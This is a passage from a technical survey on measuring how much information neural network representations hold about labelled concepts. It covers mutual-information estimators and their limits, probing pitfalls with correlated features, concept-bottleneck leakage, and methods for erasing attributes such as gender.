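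The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose a variable has an enormous number of rare values, and none of them appears twice in a sample of size N. A second variable with only about N² values would usually produce no repeats either, but its entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A rule that computes a valid lower bound for the second variable has to return a low number, so it usually returns a low number for the first one too.

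The original MINE paper claimed that the number of examples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a mistake in the paper's proof, and the corrected number grows exponentially.

The theorem hardly restricts estimates for single labels, because I(Z;C) can't exceed H(C). A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, and a part-of-speech label with 45 possible values has at most 5.5 bits, while the theorem's ceiling is already 18.5 bits with only 50 examples. Sampling error and poor probes are much bigger problems.

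A concept vector of 40 independent, balanced yes-or-no labels has 40 bits of entropy. By the theorem, guaranteeing a lower bound of 40 bits on the mutual information takes at least about 86,000 examples. A stricter result in the same paper limits lower bounds on the KL divergence between two distributions to ln N, even if one is fully known. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, apply this limit to mutual information and conclude that the number of examples must grow exponentially with it. By this limit, 40 bits could take 2^40 examples, or about a trillion. But McAllester and Stratos call the setting of the stricter result awkward for mutual information, so a trillion may be too high.

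Both figures also assume that the researcher knows nothing about the distribution. If the labels are known to be independent, their entropies add up, and

I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z) ≥ Σ H(Cᵢ) − Σ H(Cᵢ|Z) = Σ I(Z;Cᵢ)

The researcher can then bound the information about each label separately and add the 40 results, which might take only thousands of examples. This works for artificial images whose features were drawn independently, but not for real photographs or biographies, whose labels are correlated.

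### Subtracting two entropies

For a large concept vector with unknown correlations, the difficult part is H(C). The probe's average loss is an upper bound on H(C|Z), and its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N even when the loss is large. A guaranteed lower bound on H(C) is what takes so many examples. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating both entropies by cross-entropy and giving up the guarantee:

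Î(Z;C) = H_r(C) − H_q(C|Z)

Here r is a model that predicts C without Z, and q is a model that takes Z as input. Their losses are upper bounds on H(C) and H(C|Z), so the difference between them, like the estimated gains for BERT, may be too high or too low. For example, if a concept vector contains two identical labels, each carrying 1 bit, and r treats them as independent, the estimate would be 1 bit too high with a good q. For a single label, H(C) is easy to estimate from label counts, so the first term is accurate and the difference is the usual lower bound from a probe.

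They compared this with other estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, using batches of 128. These are the estimates, converted to bits:

| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies, correct model | Difference of entropies, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 | 26.6 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 | 150.3 |

The "wrong model" was only mildly wrong, using logistic curves in place of Gaussian ones. The researchers also tuned each estimator to get as close as possible to the true value, which nobody can do with real data. On English sentences and their German translations, the method estimated 55 bits, and on shuffled pairs it estimated −2.6. The true value for shuffled pairs is zero, so that estimate was off by 2.6 bits. An error of that size is small next to 55 bits but far too large for a yes-or-no label,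 which carries at most 1 bit.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Gaussian variables are not much like images or text, so Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, made realistic pairs with a known amount of mutual information. Each pair is two different images of handwritten digits with the same label, either both zeros or both ones. The images share only the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Combining four such images into a larger one gives 4 bits. For values in between, they made the second label wrong with probability β, which multiplies the information by 1 − H₂(β). They did the same with BERT's vectors for film reviews.

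No estimator was best everywhere. This table gives the mean squared errors when the true value was 10 bits:

| Estimator | Gaussian | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 18.4 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| MINE | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| NWJ, a relative of MINE without the logarithm | 8.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| SMILE, with scores limited to ±1 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

InfoNCE was off by about 4 bits on all three kinds of data. When the true value was 2 bits, every estimator in the table had a typical error of about 0.3 to 0.5 bits, which would still be large for a single concept.

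Making the critic deeper, from one layer to five, did not improve accuracy, but its width can matter. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, used critics that compress each variable into a short vector and then compare the two vectors. The estimates were too low when these vectors had fewer dimensions than the variables shared.

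The benchmarks seem to disagree about whether estimates get worse as the data gains dimensions. When Lee and Rhee enlarged their images from 100 to 10,000 pixels, MINE's estimate stayed within 0.004 of the true value of 1 bit. Gowri and colleagues used pairs of Gaussian variables that shared 1 bit through a single dimension. With up to 10,000 examples, the error never fell below 0.1 bits for KSG at 13 or more dimensions, MINE at 25 or more, or InfoNCE at 37 or more. The results probably differ because an enlarged image repeats the same information in neighbouring pixels, while the extra Gaussian dimensions were unrelated noise. A network's activations encode many things besides the concept of interest, so they are probably more like the Gaussian data.

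The number of dimensions that the variables share limits all the estimators. Lee and Rhee found that estimates became unreliable above about 4 independent sources of shared information for Gaussian data, 36 for images and 64 for text. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables with 4 bits of mutual information. They found that 256 examples were enough for a good estimate when 10 underlying dimensions carried this information, but about 100,000 were too few when 100 or 500 dimensions carried it.

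Gowri and colleagues make KSG work on large vectors by training networks to compress each variable into eight numbers, from which other networks can reconstruct both variables. They then apply KSG to the compressed versions. With 2,000 examples, this method remained stable up to 5,000 dimensions, but it fails if the variables share more dimensions than the compressed vectors have. They also tested it on pairs built from 1,024-number vectors produced by a protein language model. The true mutual information of these pairs was as high as 1 bit, and the new method's estimates were consistently close to the true values, while MINE and InfoNCE nearly always returned about zero.

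Lee and Rhee passed pairs of images through ResNet-50, an image classifier, and estimated the mutual information between the two images' representations at each layer. The estimates were higher in upper layers than in lower ones. By the data-processing inequality, the true value cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the lower-layer estimates must have been too low.

### Repeating an estimate

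*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* also gives a procedure for detecting such failures. The researcher divides the data into 2 equal parts, then 3, and so on up to 10, and estimates the mutual information in each part. If the average estimate changes in a straight line with the number of parts, the researcher extends the line to the value expected from unlimited data. If it curves, the researcher reports that the estimate failed. In a test on noisy images of the ten digits, with 16,384 pairs, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the true value was 3.32 bits.

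As the critic overfits, the estimate on training data keeps rising past the true value, while the estimate on held-out data peaks and then collapses. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training at the peak and report the training estimate from that moment. In their tests this estimate was never much too high, but nothing guarantees that, whereas the expected value of a held-out InfoNCE score never exceeds the mutual information.

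Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler kind of repetition in *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*. They studied a diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise in steps, and used MINE to estimate how much information each layer's activations contain about the clean image and about the noise. Adding connections that carry activations directly from early layers to late ones raised the estimates for the image in the middle layers and lowered those for the noise. They repeated the measurement with three random seeds, plotted the variance, and tried a second configuration of MINE.

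Repeating the estimate makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky run, but it can't reveal an error that all the runs share. The main configuration trained MINE for only 600 steps. If the extra connections made information about the image easier to extract, MINE's estimate might have been higher after 600 steps even if the activations contained no more information about the image.

### What a careful researcher would do

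These checks can be combined into a procedure for measuring a concept in Z:

1. Start with a probe if C is a single category. Critics and KSG are more useful for continuous labels.
2. Split the data into three parts, for training, choosing settings and calculating the final estimate. Keep related examples together. If tweets by one author appear in two parts, the probe can recognise the author instead of the concept.
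3. Shuffle the labels and repeat everything, including the choice of settings. The results should be close to zero. If Z contains no information about C, the real estimate has only a 5% chance of beating all of 19 shuffled ones.
4. Test the estimator on similar data with a known amount of information, because an estimator that always returns zero passes the shuffling test. Gowri and colleagues estimated 2.8 bits between the vectors of one kind of interacting protein and about zero after shuffling. MINE returned about zero for the real pairs too.
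5. Compare several estimators, critic sizes and random seeds. If InfoNCE comes close to log₂ K, use a larger batch or a different estimator.
6. Repeat the estimate on smaller parts of the data. If it is still rising with the number of examples, report it as unfinished.
7. Report an interval. If a probe's loss on any example is between 0 and F bits, then with probability 1 − δ its true average loss is within F · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) of its average on N new examples. For a probe that never gives a label a probability below 1/128, F is 7, and 10,000 examples give a margin of 0.10 bits at 95% confidence. This covers sampling error in the loss, but not information that the probe failed to find.

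An estimate near zero is harder to interpret than a high one. If no vector appears twice in the sample, labels from coin flips cannot be distinguished from labels from some fixed but very irregular function of Z, even though the true mutual information would be 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. A researcher can therefore show that Z contains information about a concept, but cannot show from a sample alone that it contains none.

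## Telling a concept apart from what is correlated with it

Even the exact value of I(Z;C) would not show that a network represents C, because Z may contain only something correlated with C. Suppose a set of biographies covers equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the surgeons are men. Let C₁ be each person's occupation and C₂ their gender, and suppose a network stores only C₁ in Z.

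Anyone who reads Z can guess the gender and be right 90% of the time, so

I(Z;C₂) = 1 − H₂(0.1) = 0.531 bits

A better estimator would only confirm this number. But to someone who already knows the occupation, Z says nothing more about gender:

I(Z;C₂|C₁) = 0 bits

Adding the scores for separate concepts also doesn't give the total information in Z. Z contains 1 bit about occupation and 0.531 bits about gender, which sum to 1.531 bits. But Z has only two equally common values, so it can't contain more than 1 bit in total. The sum even exceeds the entropy of the two labels together, 1.469 bits.

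The chain rule shows what went wrong. The uncertainty about two labels is the uncertainty about one plus whatever uncertainty about the other remains after that:

H(C₁,C₂) = H(C₁) + H(C₂|C₁)

The same is true for someone who has read Z. Subtracting the two versions gives

I(Z;C₁,C₂) = I(Z;C₁) + I(Z;C₂|C₁) = 1 + 0 = 1 bit

For a longer concept vector, each label's term is conditional on all the labels before it. Adding up unconditional scores counts the overlap between labels more than once. With two labels, the excess is I(C₁;C₂) − I(C₁;C₂|Z), which here is 0.531 − 0. If the labels are independent, the sum of their separate scores can't exceed the information Z contains about them jointly, but it can fall short. For example, if Z records whether two fair coin flips match, it contains no information about either flip alone but 1 bit about the pair.

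Taking the labels in the opposite order gives the same total but splits it differently, with 0.531 bits for gender and then 0.469 for occupation. The chain rule therefore gives the correct total for the whole concept vector but doesn't show which concept Z stores. Conditioning each label on the other is more helpful. Z has 0.469 bits of information about occupation once gender is known, and none about gender once occupation is known.

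### What conditioning can fix

A researcher can estimate I(Z;C₂|C₁) by conditional probing, with occupation as the baseline. They can also study nurses and surgeons separately, or select biographies so that gender and occupation are independent, much as Elazar and Goldberg balanced their dataset of tweets.

The accuracy of the labels limits how well conditioning works. Suppose annotators record the wrong occupation for a random 5% of people. Z contains the true occupation, so it carries information about gender that the recorded occupation does not, and the conditional information rises from 0 to H₂(0.14) − H₂(0.1) = 0.115 bits. A researcher who overlooked the label errors would take this as evidence that the network stores gender.

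Strong correlations make two concepts hard to tell apart. If occupation and gender agreed 99% of the time, the information about occupation that gender can't account for would fall from 0.469 bits to 0.08, which estimation error could easily hide. If they always agreed, both conditional scores would be zero, and no analysis of this dataset could show which of the two Z stores. Conditioning also requires labels, and the network might store neither gender nor occupation but a third concept, correlated with both, that nobody has labeled.

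### Why probes use features they do not need

So far, Z has not contained gender. But even when a representation does contain the concept, and the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy, a linear probe can still rely on correlated features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

The assumptions favour the probe. Some activations depend only on the concept and separate its two labels perfectly, while the rest serve the network's main task. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which chooses the boundary with the largest possible distance to the nearest training examples. A logistic probe approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on labels that a linear boundary can separate.

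Let w be the best weights that use only the concept's activations, scaled to length 1, and let m be their margin. Now suppose that the main-task activations also separate the labels of the nearest examples, though not necessarily of any others. Then some direction u in those activations, also of length 1, puts each of the nearest examples at least a distance g on the correct side. Mixing in a small amount ε of u gives

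new weights = √(1 − ε²) · w + ε · u
new distance to the nearest examples ≥ √(1 − ε²) · m + ε · g

The first term falls by only about ε²m/2, while the second adds εg, so for a small ε the distance grows. All other examples started farther away, and a small enough change can't make them the nearest. The probe that uses only the concept therefore doesn't have the largest margin, so training won't produce it.

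For example, let z₁ encode gender and z₂ occupation. The dataset has two women, at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of z₁ always gives the gender, with a margin of 1. But a probe that weights z₁ and z₂ equally has a margin of 1.41, so training produces that probe instead. It relies on occupation as much as on gender, even though this doesn't improve accuracy.

The probe's score is correct here because Z does contain gender, but its direction is wrong, which affects any method that uses the direction. Amnesic probing, for example, projects the direction out, which replaces z₂ with (z₂ − z₁)/2. Suppose the network predicts occupation from the sign of z₂. For the people at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the new value is 0, so the network has to guess and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The projection also makes the network's predictions depend on gender, which they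 did not before.

Kumar and colleagues looked for the same failure in real networks. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same concept label, so that the concept could not help with the task, and then removed the concept by repeated projection. In one task, the classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated, accuracy eventually fell to chance. In two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that all these classifiers used the concept. The method's control might not have prevented the mistake, because random directions need not overlap with the features that the task depends on.

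Stopping the projections early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of the examples. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

The proof covers only fixed representations and max-margin probes, but the experiments did not depend on those assumptions. Kumar and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no access to the features themselves, which is to test a classifier on the examples that break the correlation:

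spuriousness = |1 − (its accuracy on these examples / the accuracy of a classifier known not to use the correlated feature)|

Among the nurses and surgeons, these examples are the male nurses and female surgeons. A probe that predicts gender from occupation is correct for 90% of people overall but wrong for all of these.

### Detecting horses without seeing a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do using only correlated features. They used ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars. For each object, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with it and 50 without. Then they collected images that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing the object, and trained a second probe to tell these from ordinary images without it, so none of the second probe's training images contained the object.

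It still detected the real object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the normal probe. At these accuracies, the probes' outputs convey at least 0.17 and 0.30 bits, respectively. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (identical directions have a similarity of 1), compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

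Some of this overlap may be legitimate. A probe might mistake a cow for a horse because both have four legs and a long face, and a probe trained on cows would learn part of what a horse looks like. But the visualisations also show features that aren't part of the object. The direction for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky tends to appear there. The directions were still partly specific to their concepts. Moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the probability of a given dog breed about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes.

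### Layers trained to hold named concepts

Deciding in advance what each activation should mean does not always avoid these problems. A concept bottleneck model has a layer that predicts named concepts, and the rest of the network computes its answer from those predictions alone. For example, a doctor could see that a diagnosis depends on "increased tremors". But the predictions often contain other information too, which researchers call leakage.

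In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a dataset with no 4s or 5s. A second network then used these two predictions to decide whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the true concept labels were always "no" and so gave no information about whether the digit was odd. The two predictions must therefore have contained at least 0.11 bits of that information.

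The reason is that a concept prediction is a probability, and this depends on how far the image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". It therefore says something about the image even when the answer is obvious. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with concepts that had no meaning at all. They drew random boundaries through the space of possible images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and labelled each image by which side it was on. They compared how well the true labels and a network's predicted probabilities could be used to tell odd digits from even ones:

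| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from the true labels | Accuracy from the predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the images themselves was 99% accurate. With enough random concepts, most of the relevant information in the image gets through the bottleneck, so high accuracy doesn't show that the named concepts matter for the task.

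Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to decorrelate its concept activations, but this did not stop the leakage. They could still predict each of three concepts from any part of the layer. Two variables can be uncorrelated and still share information, as with gender and the activation that is 0 for men and ±1 for women.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as a conditional mutual information. Let C be the vector of true concept labels, Z the activations of the bottleneck layer, and Y the answer that the network should give:

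leakage = I(Z;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Z,C)

Leakage is the information the bottleneck contains about the answer beyond what the true concepts contain. In the random-concept experiment, it corresponds to the gap between the two columns of accuracies. Information in the true concept labels does not count as leakage, even if the concepts are meaningless.

They estimate each term from the loss of a separate classifier, one given only C and the other given both C and Z. To test the method, they generated artificial datasets of 500 to 10,000 examples with 500 or 2,500 input features. One group of features determined the concept labels. The rest leaked into the bottleneck's values and also affected the answer. Moving more features into the first group should therefore lower the estimate, and it nearly always did.

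Of the classifiers tested, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, showed the expected decline most consistently. A network with one hidden layer was less consistent when the data were noisy. Random forests often gave negative estimates, as happened with some of the gains for BERT, and their estimates hardly changed with the amount of leakage. The tests checked only whether the estimates fell when they should, not whether the number of bits was right.

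I(Z;Y|C) doesn't measure how much information one concept's activation contains about another concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore use two scores, one for leakage about the task and one for leakage between concepts. They report that the scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone intervenes on its concepts. Such interventions are important because a doctor who sees that the model has missed a tremor should be able to correct that concept and get a better diagnosis.

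*Position* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage on the grounds that lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so an accurate model needs some information from outside the list. Another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments illustrates this. The task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. The true concepts leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so no model without leakage could be right more than 75% of the time. The trained model was over 90% accurate, and each of its two concept activations also contained information about the third number. But someone reading those two concepts would misunderstand how the model reached its answers.

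### Is the concept inside the subspace, and is anything else?

Researchers who look for a concept in an ordinary network often end up with a subspace, a small set of directions that supposedly holds it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures of whether it does. Retention and leakage describe how well the subspace contains the concept, while purity and interference describe how well it is separated from another concept. (Leakage here means information left outside the subspace, not unintended information in a bottleneck.)

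| Measure | Definition | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A probe's accuracy on the concept, using only the subspace | As high as with all of Z |
| Leakage | A probe's accuracy on the concept, using only the rest of Z | No better than guessing the most common label |
| Purity | A probe's error rate on the other concept, using only the subspace | As high as guessing the most common label |
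| Interference | A probe's error rate on the other concept, using only the rest of Z | As low as with all of Z |

They tested two ways of finding subspaces for gender and occupation in BERT's vectors for the biographies, using either the weights of a linear probe or LEACE. Both gender subspaces had nearly perfect retention, but gender was still easy to predict from what remained of Z after they removed the probe's subspace. BERT therefore encodes gender redundantly, and a subspace from which one can predict gender perfectly is not necessarily the only one. Conclusions about the shape or position of one such subspace may not hold for another.

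The separation measures can also give different results depending on which concept's subspace is tested. The gender subspace seemed well separated from occupation, but this was partly because it is hard to distinguish 28 occupations along a single direction. The occupation subspaces, which have more dimensions, contained information about gender, and removing the one found by LEACE made gender harder to predict.

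None of these scores is conditional, so they have the same weakness as I(Z;C₂). In the example with nurses and surgeons, Z stores only occupation, but a probe on it gets gender wrong only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The subspace would therefore look impure. Occupation and gender are also correlated in the real biographies, so some of the impurity that Naowarat and colleagues found would remain in any subspace that held occupation perfectly.

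Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this uncertainty by generating sentences with controlled correlations. Each sentence had labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and they varied how often particular labels, such as positive sentiment and science, appeared together. The quality of linear probes on two language models stayed steady up to correlations of about 0.5 and then declined. The correlation among the nurses and surgeons is 0.8, which is in the range where probes get worse.

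Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which re-encode activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most of these features seemed to track only one concept, but changing a feature to steer the model's output often changed several concepts at once. A feature that predicts only one concept may therefore still affect others.

### Auditing many concepts at once

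Conditioning on every other concept is difficult when there are dozens of them and only a few hundred labelled examples. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) uses variance instead of information to make this manageable. Its method, ICON, measures the share of the variance in a layer's activations that each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome the network was trained to predict.

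ICON first finds non-overlapping combinations of the concepts and the outcome that best match patterns in Z. It then divides each combination's variance among the original concepts, assigning any shared variance to the concept that contributes most. This resembles applying the chain rule with the strongest concept first, so that each later concept is credited only with what it adds. ICON reports the remainder as unexplained.

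For the nurses and surgeons, this rule would assign all the variance to occupation and none to gender, which is correct. If gender were the only concept on the researcher's list, it would explain 0.8² = 64% of the variance, and the other 36% would be unexplained. The researcher could at least tell from that remainder that something was missing.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images with 100 possible concepts, only 15 of which affected the networks' representations. They measured its error on a scale from 0 (every concept's share is right) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts was raised from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of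 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON.

They also added a picture of a microscope lens to some photographs of skin cancer. A network trained without the lens could not have learned to rely on it. When they tested this network on photographs where the lens was correlated with melanoma, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strong the correlation, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12%. In networks trained on photographs with the lens, ICON's figure for the output layer rose to as much as 43% as the networks relied more on the lens.

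These tests support using ICON to find such shortcuts, but its rule for shared variance is a convention. If a network uses two correlated concepts, ICON attributes the variance they share to the stronger one. ICON is also linear, so it would count a concept encoded by exclusive-or as unexplained. Finally, a concept can explain little of a layer's variance but strongly affect the output, or explain much of the variance without later layers using it.

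## Testing whether a concept has been erased from a representation

Suppose a hospital or company wants to share a set of vectors without revealing a sensitive concept such as gender. It can pass each vector Z through an eraser, a function that turns Z into a new vector Z′, and release only Z′. Researchers use two standards to judge whether the eraser has removed the concept.

### Equal distributions and equal averages

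Full independence means I(Z′;C) = 0, so the erased vectors must have the same distribution for every value of C. An eraser that turns every input into the same vector would meet this standard, as *MUtE* points out, so researchers also have to measure how much other information survives.

Linear guardedness requires only that the erased vectors have the same average for every value of C. A linear probe's average score is then also the same for every value of C, so by the same argument as for the exclusive-or code, its log loss is no better than that of a constant prediction. A nonlinear probe may still predict C, as with the activation that is 0 for men and ±1 for women.

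### How LEACE makes the averages equal

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for equalising the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible. Let μ be the average of all the vectors, Σ their covariance matrix, and d the difference between the average vectors of two classes. Then

w = Σ⁻¹d
Z′ = Z − d · (w·(Z − μ)) / (w·d)

The vector w is proportional to the weights of the linear probe that best predicts C by least squares. LEACE scores each vector with this probe, then moves it parallel to d, the difference between the class averages, by an amount proportional to its score. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·d, and LEACE scales the moves so that the class averages shift by amounts that differ by exactly d, which makes them equal. No other affine eraser (one that only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant) does this with a smaller average squared change.

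In the previous section's example of four people, the women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), the men are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), and the second activation encodes occupation. Here d = (4, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the formula gives Z′ = (−z₂, z₂). Both genders now occupy the same two points, and the second activation is unchanged. The projection used in amnesic probing changed that activation because it moved vectors along the probe's weights instead of along the difference between the averages.

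LEACE achieves full independence in this small example, but in general it does not. In the exclusive-or code, both classes already have an average of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing and the full bit of mutual information remains.

Real vectors also keep much of their nonlinear information after LEACE. He, Li and colleagues (2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*) applied LEACE to four vision models' vectors for photographs of faces. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random face with the erased attribute above a random face without it. Chance is 0.5. On the data used to fit LEACE, linear probes scored exactly 0.5, as the formula guarantees. On new faces they scored 0.54 to 0.55, because LEACE had estimated the averages from a sample. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the same new faces.

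### Why a failed probe proves little

Probes, MINE and InfoNCE all give lower bounds on mutual information, so a high score on held-out data shows that the concept has not been fully removed. If a probe fails, I(Z′;C) could still be anything from zero to H(C), so a low score does not prove removal. Showing that nothing remains requires a proof about the eraser, which applies only when its assumptions hold.

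A low probe score does not prove that a concept has been erased, because a reversible edit can make the concept harder for a probe to detect without changing I(Z;C). Simai and colleagues tested this with vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Probes identified toxic prompts 86.8% of the time before any edit. After MiMiC, a method that shifts and rescales vectors to match a target group, new probes did so 71.3% of the time. When they first undid the edit with its exact inverse, which any outsider who knows the formula could also do, probes were right 84.9% of the time.

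### Does training against an adversary minimise mutual information?

A common way to erase a concept is to train an adversary network to predict C from Z′ while training an encoder to produce a Z′ that makes the adversary fail. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe a method of this kind as minimising the mutual information between a concept and the images a model generates.

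The bound runs in the wrong direction for this. If q is the adversary,

I(Z′;C) = [H(C) − H_q(C|Z′)] + KL(p‖q)

The encoder raises the adversary's loss, which lowers the part in brackets. That part is only a lower bound on the information, so the information can stay the same if the KL divergence grows by the same amount. For example, an encoder could hide gender from a linear adversary by storing it as an exclusive-or code. The adversary's loss would rise to 1 bit, the same as for guessing, while I(Z′;C) stayed at 1 bit.

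The argument would work if the adversary were always the best possible predictor, since the KL divergence would then be zero. Fu and colleagues assume this in their proof of convergence. They also claim a guarantee based on the error rate e of the best possible adversary:

I(X;C) ≤ log(1/(1 − 2e))

Here X is a generated image and C records whether the prompt asked for the concept. This bound cannot be right, because it equals zero when the adversary is never wrong, which is when leakage is greatest, and grows without limit as the adversary's accuracy approaches chance. The mistake is in the use of Fano's inequality, which bounds H(C|X) above by H₂(e) and therefore gives a lower bound on the information.

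There is a correct upper bound. For a yes-or-no label, the uncertainty that remains is at least 2e bits, so if both values are equally common,

1 − H₂(e) ≤ I(X;C) ≤ 1 − 2e

An error rate of 40% puts the information between 0.03 and 0.2 bits, whereas the formula of Fu and colleagues gives 2.3 bits, more than the label contains. But the upper bound requires the error rate of the best possible predictor, which nobody can measure. A trained adversary may make more errors than this predictor, which would make the calculated upper bound too low. Fu and colleagues try to address this problem with a theorem about how well a classifier's error on a sample predicts its error on new data, but the theorem cannot rule out a better classifier of another design.

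Elazar and Goldberg had already found this problem in practice in 2018. They trained tweet encoders against an adversary that predicted attributes of the tweets' writers, until its accuracy on development data was at chance. They then trained a new classifier on the finished encoder's vectors for the same data, and it predicted the attributes substantially better than chance across several tasks, attributes and datasets. The encoder had learned to prevent one adversary, at one stage of training, from predicting the attributes, whereas the new classifier could be trained for as long as needed on vectors that no longer changed. They advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive features.

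Training directly on an estimate of mutual information has not worked well either. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, tried to remove gender from GloVe, a published set of word vectors, by maximising I(Z′;Z) − I(Z′;C) with four different estimators. They compared the results with their own method, KRaM, which pushes apart the vectors of words with the same gender label while keeping the overall volume of the space roughly constant:

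| Method | Gender accuracy | Neighbours kept | Match with human judgements of word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| InfoNCE | 64.0% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| MINE | 76.8% | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| CLUB | 98.1% | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| KNIFE | 50.2% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 | 0.48 |

For each word, "neighbours kept" measures how much of the closest half of all words stays the same after erasure, so random vectors would score 0.5. KNIFE removed all the gender information the probe could detect, but it also removed nearly everything else.

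Lower bounds are suitable for I(Z′;Z), which the eraser maximises, but not for I(Z′;C), which it minimises. This may explain why InfoNCE and MINE left gender recoverable. CLUB is designed to give an upper bound, which suits minimisation, but the bound is guaranteed only when CLUB uses the true conditional probabilities, and these have to be learned. These problems with the bounds don't explain why other information was lost. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from training an estimator and an eraser at the same time.

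### What perfect erasure has to cost

Suppose an eraser that computes Z′ from Z alone achieves full independence. Z′ depends on C only through Z, so I(Z;Z′) equals the information that Z and C together give about Z′. The chain rule and I(Z′;C) = 0 then give

I(Z;Z′) = I(Z′;C) + I(Z;Z′|C) = H(Z|C) − H(Z|Z′,C)

The last term is never negative, so the eraser can preserve at most H(Z|C), which is H(Z) − I(Z;C). In the best case, erasing a concept removes exactly as much information as Z had about it. An eraser reaches this limit if Z′ and C together determine Z.

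An eraser can't always remove a concept and keep all the other information. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men. Women have one of two vectors, with probabilities 70% and 30%, and men have one of two other vectors, with the same probabilities. An eraser can merge the two common vectors into one and the two rare vectors into another, which removes the full bit about gender and keeps the other 0.88 bits. But if the men's vectors each had probability 50%, an eraser that didn't add randomness would have to merge all four vectors to make the distributions for women and men match. That would remove the other information too.

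*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most an eraser can preserve and the conditions for reaching that maximum. Its eraser assumes a finite set of possible vectors with a known distribution, which is hard to estimate from a small dataset. According to *MUtE*, it also assumes that no vector occurs in more than one class, and that the vectors' probabilities within each class are the same apart from their order, as in the 70–30 example.

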